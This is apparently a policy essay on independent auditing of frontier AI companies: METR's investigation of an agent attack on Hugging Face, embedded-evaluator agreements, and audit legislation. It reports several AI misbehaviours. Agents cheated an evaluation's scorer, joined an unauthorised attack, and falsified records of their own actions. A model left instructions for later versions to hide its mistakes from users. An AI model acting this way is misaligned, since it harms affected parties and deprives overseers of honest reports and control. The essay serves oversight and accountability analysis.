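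OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have misled the investigators, since it might have left out agents that behaved differently. After they pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

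The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because the investigators had two sets of records to compare, they could test whether the company had supplied everything relevant, which readers of a company's report cannot do.

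They found that the trouble began with an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit specified software vulnerabilities. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them shared information on the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, more than to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a result, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, some questioned whether it was ethical, and one refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but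 none did.

These findings are more tentative than the numbers make them look. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

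Some of the evidence was also unreliable because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR noticed were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. Auditors of AI companies may therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has altered the evidence.

OpenAI drew on the investigation when it wrote its own report. METR added an outside judgement of the agents' motives and collaboration, based on records that the public cannot see. METR did not check OpenAI's report and had not read it before publication. OpenAI and METR had also agreed to exclude how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, which ended on 13 July, although agents later compromised parts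 of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

These exclusions cover much of what a regulator would want to know. METR had proposed a fuller investigation, which would trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the company's fixes addressed them. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The shorter investigation also did not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. That omission looks more important because California's lawsuit alleges many other losses of control.

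OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased the rest and said it had noted in the report any other redaction important to its conclusions. It also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and said this had affected some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who didn't need an invitation would not have had this concern.

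### Reviewing a company's own reasoning

A quicker option is for outsiders to review a risk assessment the company has already written. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might take harmful actions of their own accord. The report concluded that the risk that they would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released METR's review alongside it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though some of them work at METR.

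Reviewers can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That does not mean the risk was high. METR had access to non-public material, so an ordinary reader would have had trouble reaching the same verdict with confidence.

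Reviewers who see the full text can also tell the public whether a company has used redactions to hide weaknesses. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report and other materials. The review describes the redactions and finds that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

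A reviewer who relies on a company's report will probably miss anything the company didn't know. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, which led it to revise an earlier risk rating, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap must have begun by September 2025, but Anthropic had not noticed it by the time of its February report. A reviewer could have found every step of that report's argument convincing and still reached the wrong conclusion. Finding the gap would have required testing the filters or examining their records.

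Reviewers may also miss information that a company knows but leaves out of its report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in the August report, but he based his favourable view on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Checking that assumption requires access to the company's records and staff.

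METR's two reviews of the August report show how much access can vary, even for a single document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers, who began before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

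To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report, METR had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even though both sides thought the risk was low, because an early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare before the risk becomes high.

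The additional data came from METR's wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies speed up their own research.

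METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the expertise to understand such a report could question METR's interpretation without revealing the details to competitors.

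## What may evaluators working inside a company see and publish?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

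In late September Apollo Research argued that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing a final checkpoint could not have caught it. It concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. An employee who finds something odd in a log can open the code that produced it and ask the engineer who wrote it. METR's investigators couldn't do this at OpenAI after the attack, because they had to request any data they wanted.

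Both companies have since made agreements with evaluators on quite different terms. At Anthropic, METR's staff can see most of what the company's own risk teams see, and they can publish without Anthropic's permission. OpenAI gives evaluators material selected to suit an agreed question. One of these evaluators, Apollo, cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

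### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff could therefore tell METR about problems it didn't know to ask about.

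There are exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). It is unclear whether METR cannot see this material or can see it but not publish it. CNA describes it as off limits, but an earlier version of its story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists it among the grounds for redaction, as does UA.News.

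The difference could matter a good deal for architecture. Companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to monitor it. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitors would catch less, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not realise why. The exception for customer data may also leave METR unable to check how often dangerous requests get past Anthropic's filters in ordinary use. But that exception is easier to defend, because customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations.

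METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those METR had with OpenAI in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But redactions can still remove important evidence, as they did from METR's study of Anthropic's research speedup. If METR disputes a redaction, readers will know about the disagreement but have little basis for deciding who is right.

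METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More of the company's information | Their findings, without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar rights to the second tier |

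SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and in October it was in talks with Hugging Face.

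Starting a new partner on a narrow question seems reasonable, particularly when the subject is biological weapons. The approval requirement is harder to justify. It makes a favourable review less informative, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have published an unfavourable one.

Anthropic initially wanted stricter terms than the ones it offered METR. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

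### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, the day California sued it. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study or test AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that the evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible. Each evaluator's access depends on what it is evaluating.

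Apollo will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

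Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how it intervened in training, and examples of behaviour its monitors flagged.

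Apollo Research needs the training records because testing a finished model may reveal that it deceives people but not why. For example, a company might teach a model to cheat by rewarding it for passing a test without checking how it passed. Apollo had already proposed that outsiders routinely conduct "training-run assessments", which would examine not only the rewards a model received and its intermediate checkpoints but also the company's response to warning signs.

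In its alignment assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, and monitoring records. But it cannot follow a problem into a different run. This could be a serious limitation, because most of the danger may come from a model that METR is not studying, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

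OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring. In an earlier exercise, published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. This is decent evidence that OpenAI will let outsiders publish unflattering results, at least about technical weaknesses it can fix.

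Transluce will review for gaps the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

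Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work probably won't tell outsiders much about whether the company's claims are true.

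### What Apollo can publish

Apollo plans two public reports. The first will cover what OpenAI's training rewarded. The second will cover how the models behave in tests and in OpenAI's own work, and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. In both, Apollo will explain how it reached its conclusions and which questions it could not answer.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI therefore has no general veto over the reports, but it can influence them earlier by withholding information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and by choosing which staff Apollo talks to.

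If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for evaluators to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

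| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams have; exceptions for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Duration | No fixed term reported | Four months |
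| Choice of questions | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; findings from staff need attestation or independent support |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

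### An engineer reports a lapse

Suppose an engineer knows that someone switched off monitoring of a training run for a week, and that a manager decided not to find out what the model did then. The engineer wants to tell an outside evaluator.

At Anthropic, the engineer could tell METR as they would tell a colleague. METR could look for the gap in the monitoring records, ask the manager about it, and publish what it found. Anthropic could redact details of the model's design. If the manager had asked the company's lawyers for advice, Anthropic could probably also keep that correspondence out of the report. Legal privilege does not usually cover the underlying facts, so METR should still be able to say that nobody monitored the run for a week. If Anthropic redacted that as well, METR could say publicly that it objected, but could not reveal what had been redacted.

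At OpenAI, if the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before hearing the details, and an engineer who feared for their job might decide to say nothing. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo could hear the full account, but before publishing it, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation or look for the gap itself.

Apollo would have a fair chance of finding the gap, because it has access to monitoring systems. It would find it much harder to establish that the manager had decided not to investigate, since the best evidence might be a private message or other conversation. If OpenAI refused to attest to that decision, the public might read only that Apollo could not determine how the company had responded to a gap in monitoring, and that OpenAI had declined to confirm relevant information. A careful reader would be suspicious, but would not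 know what the manager had done.

The outcome would be worse if an Anthropic engineer took a similar story about biological safeguards to SecureBio. Apollo can at least report a refusal, but under the first-tier rules Anthropic could refuse SecureBio permission to publish, and the public might hear nothing.

OpenAI's attestation rule asks the company to confirm accusations against itself. This gives it too much control, particularly when it also holds the records that could prove an accusation. There is a sensible argument for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and it would be unfair to publish a serious accusation based on one conversation. But Apollo could handle this by stating how well supported each claim is and printing the company's reply.

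### The evaluators' own standards

METR published its proposals for this kind of work on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted companies to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Both agreements do fairly well on openness, because METR can dispute redactions and Apollo can describe what it could not see. Anthropic's encouragement to staff is a partial step towards private interviews, but is weaker than a guarantee that managers will not learn who spoke. OpenAI's rule for unapproved staff directly conflicts with the proposal.

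METR also set out three subjects for outsiders to investigate. The first is alignment, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. The second is control, meaning whether a company's internal agents could get away with causing serious harm. The third is how much AI is accelerating the company's own research.

OpenAI's plans with METR cover alignment and monitoring, but not acceleration, which METR has already studied at Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. For experiments on unreleased models, METR had said that evaluators should ideally be able to use much the same code and infrastructure as the company's own researchers, such as its simulation tools and the code it trains models with.

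Apollo's principles, published on 30 September, call for evaluators to test specific claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides for both. On 1 October, in an outline of how to evaluate models for scheming, Apollo said that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access". Four months is much longer than the week that evaluators often get before a release, but the access is not persistent, and OpenAI will keep training models after the team leaves. The team also gets only selected materials and approved contacts, which is less than the employee-equivalent access that Apollo called essential in September.

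METR's access at Anthropic is closer to Apollo's standard, but its remit is broader than a list of claims. If OpenAI says that its training does not reward subversion, Apollo can examine that claim and give readers a fairly clear answer. But an evaluator with a broad remit is more likely to find problems that the company never made a claim about, and many of the worst surprises are likely to be problems of this kind.

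### Small teams and limited access

Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of examined processes, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, but he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

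Apollo's team of six can do much more than earlier visitors could. If it works full time for four months, it will have roughly 520 person-days, compared with 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who spent six days on site. But more time does not make AI assistance reliable. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the output of the agents they used for analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A larger team with the same tools might just have more unreliable summaries to check.

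Evaluators can also sample records instead of reading them all. If they examined 300 incident records chosen at random from a large archive and found that the company had handled all of them properly, they could say with 95% confidence that it had mishandled fewer than about 1% of the incidents in the archive. The arithmetic is the same as for 300 clean test runs. A small team could do this, provided it chose the sample itself and the archive was complete. If the company chose the records, the evaluators could infer little about the rest. OpenAI's limits on access therefore seem a bigger problem than the size of Apollo's team.

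Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none had access to its internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what the evaluators are missing. Evaluators could also learn from the messages what worried staff before anyone wrote an official account.

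In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an evaluation team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company has to check the background of anyone who will handle its secrets. But if it can reject someone for other reasons, it can keep out the evaluator most likely to give it trouble.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, more bluntly called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him, so he has reason to be angry, but the published terms support his main point. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating. He notes that its announcement cites the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the companies signed in September, but does not mention Altman's pledge.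 He is still glad that OpenAI picked credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow.

In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. Starting small makes some sense when a mistake could expose a company's most valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a company would reasonably want to know how well an evaluator can protect what it learns.

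Security is a weaker reason for restricting conversations. If an evaluator has passed the company's checks and works on its hardware, talking to an engineer who is not on an approved list adds little risk. The company could protect trade secrets by making redactions before the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator could dispute them. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests this is workable, since Anthropic has similar secrets and competes with many of the same companies.

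### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House agreement, which commits them to independent evaluations. Google and Meta had already given METR access to unreleased internal models for its risk assessment in February and March. xAI has given METR access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. An evaluator can use tokens to test what a model does, but needs access to the company's staff and records to find out how the company responds when a test goes badly.

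## How independent are the evaluators, and should audits be required by law?

Evaluators who need a company's permission to read its records and question its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it doesn't pay them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it admitted that worry about future invitations affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack.

### What evaluators get from companies

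Payment is the most obvious way for an evaluator to depend on a company. OpenAI says it offers all its outside testers compensation, in money or free use of its models, and that the compensation never depends on the results. Some testers decline it. Even under this policy, an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

METR relies on donations, including a large grant through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. If a company stopped giving METR free tokens, donors could pay for it to use public models, but they couldn't buy access to unreleased models, which aren't for sale. Companies therefore probably have more influence over METR through access to unreleased models than through free tokens.

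Companies also decide which evaluators to invite back. By late September 2026, METR had listed 22 assessments, 19 of which it labels as partnerships with the company concerned. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic funding. OpenAI's general offer of compensation would cover Apollo too, so Apollo should state in its two planned reports on OpenAI what, if anything, the company paid it.

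Commercial evaluators may have much more at stake than the evaluation fee, because a harsh finding could damage a far more valuable deal with the company they are evaluating. Accenture owns Faculty, Anthropic's testing partner. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's bioweapons trial, and Anthropic later announced that Deloitte would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. There is no evidence that either relationship has affected an evaluation.

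Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar ban for AI would be easy to write, but it would exclude some of the large firms that could most quickly hire and train auditors.

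Personal ties are harder to regulate. Beth Barnes of METR and Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, both used to work at OpenAI. Government bodies recruit from the same companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) relays a report that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was in line to run CAISI, the US government's testing body, until the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was joining. Most people who understand frontier models well learned about them at a frontier company, so excluding all of these people would leave few good evaluators. It seems more sensible to make them sell their shares and wait a year or two before assessing a former employer.

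### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting factories to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years in a sample of 473 factories.

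About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians later repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the technicians' readings put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

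The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. That is small compared with the usual differences between factories, but the pollution limits had not changed. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, random assignment or the repeat readings.

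Central payment would be easy to adopt for AI evaluations. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer, choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed amount. The developer then couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. This would also help nonprofits such as METR, because their access would no longer depend on an invitation.

Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could all take the same readings, because AI evaluators specialise. A regulator that drew names at random might send biosecurity experts to inspect a training run. The regulator, rather than the company, could still pick from the few organisations qualified in each subject.

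Repeat checks would also need to change, because there are so few frontier companies. Suppose six companies were audited each year and a regulator rechecked each audit with a probability of one in five. The chance that it would recheck none in a given year is 0.8^6, or about 26%. The regulator would do better to recheck a random part of every audit.

The biggest difference is what the auditors measure. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second technician could repeat the measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely about the same model. Rechecking would work better for questions of fact, such as whether a company ran the tests it describes on the version it released.

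Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory for exceeding the pollution limit, so factories had a reason to respond to an honest audit. An honest report on an AI company might have no effect if no law requires the company to act on a bad result.

### Government testers

Government evaluators avoid most of the financial conflicts. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need to please companies to survive, and it has published some unflattering results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for every system it had tested. The report also credited companies with progress. The institute's experts needed roughly 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

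But the institute still depends on companies for access. In April 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and called it the most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The institute also found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer, the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, so it couldn't say whether the fix worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

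In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say which companies had taken part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders could not tell what the government had tested or found.

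A government tester also answers to politicians, who may have their own reasons to help or harm a company. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Such a company might reasonably worry that officials would use a test result as a pretext to harm it. Publishing the framework would make this harder, because outsiders could check whether the government had treated companies alike.

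On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

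### State laws on audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 only requires companies to disclose how they use outside assessors, and New York dropped the audit requirement from the final version of its act.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 approach the problem differently. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. It would not require any company to hire an auditor. SB 813 would let private organisations approved by the state certify developers who volunteer. In its original form, it offered certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

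This defence would give companies a strong reason to take part, but also to look for the easiest certifier. If a certifier made a mistake, people harmed as a result could find it harder to win compensation. Amodei's November proposal is better on this point because, according to InfoCom, companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new safety rules.

Companies disagree about what states should require. Anthropic supported an AI safety measure that the Massachusetts Senate passed, while OpenAI objected to the measure's AI provisions and recommended a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

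### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Proposals in Congress to require audits have usually come with limits on state law. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed requiring audits twice a year and freezing state laws about AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A letter from 203 state legislators also opposed the freeze.

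In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess frontier companies. But as introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October would make a similar trade. Anthropic confirmed that it was sharing the draft with lawmakers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell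 the department within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, while the FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing requirements for them. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set such standards or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment supports him. Banning pay that depends on an audit's results does little if the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

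Even a damning audit might have little effect under the bill. Only a federal court could stop a model, and it would not have to defer to the evaluator's findings. Wiblin notes that any order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. The bill would also override state audit rules, so Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

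Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's June policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas were too new. He said Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He thought the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did.

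Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators. He also said Anthropic was preparing proposals on what to require of evaluators and was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator most likely to pass it.

In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. It improves on the FRONTIER Act by having auditors work continuously and giving them better access to information, although he thinks the access rules may conflict with the constitutional limits on searches. He also suggested, charitably, that the federal powers may be weak because a hostile president could abuse strong ones.

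This fear is understandable after what happened to Anthropic in 2026, and it is a good reason to let a court review an order to shut down a model. It is a much weaker reason to leave auditors unlicensed. A hostile administration could perhaps refuse to license competent evaluators, but Congress could guard against that by letting courts review refusals or letting states license evaluators too. Nor is the fear a reason to override Illinois's audits, since state audits would give the president no extra power over the company.

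Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), reversed the draft on both points. Its five principles for federal legislation include embedded evaluators, as well as testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and states could adopt stricter rules than the federal ones.

| Proposal | Who could evaluate companies | State audit laws | Power to stop a model |
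|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Evaluators who meet standards and licensing requirements | Overridden; Trahan's November revision would keep more protective ones | Emergency shutdown authority |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Overridden; Anthropic has promised changes | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
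| Amodei's outline (November) | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Kept if stricter than federal law | Government could block training or deployment if safeguards lag behind capabilities |

Bullock called Amodei's essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported so far attempted none of the things Amodei now recommends.

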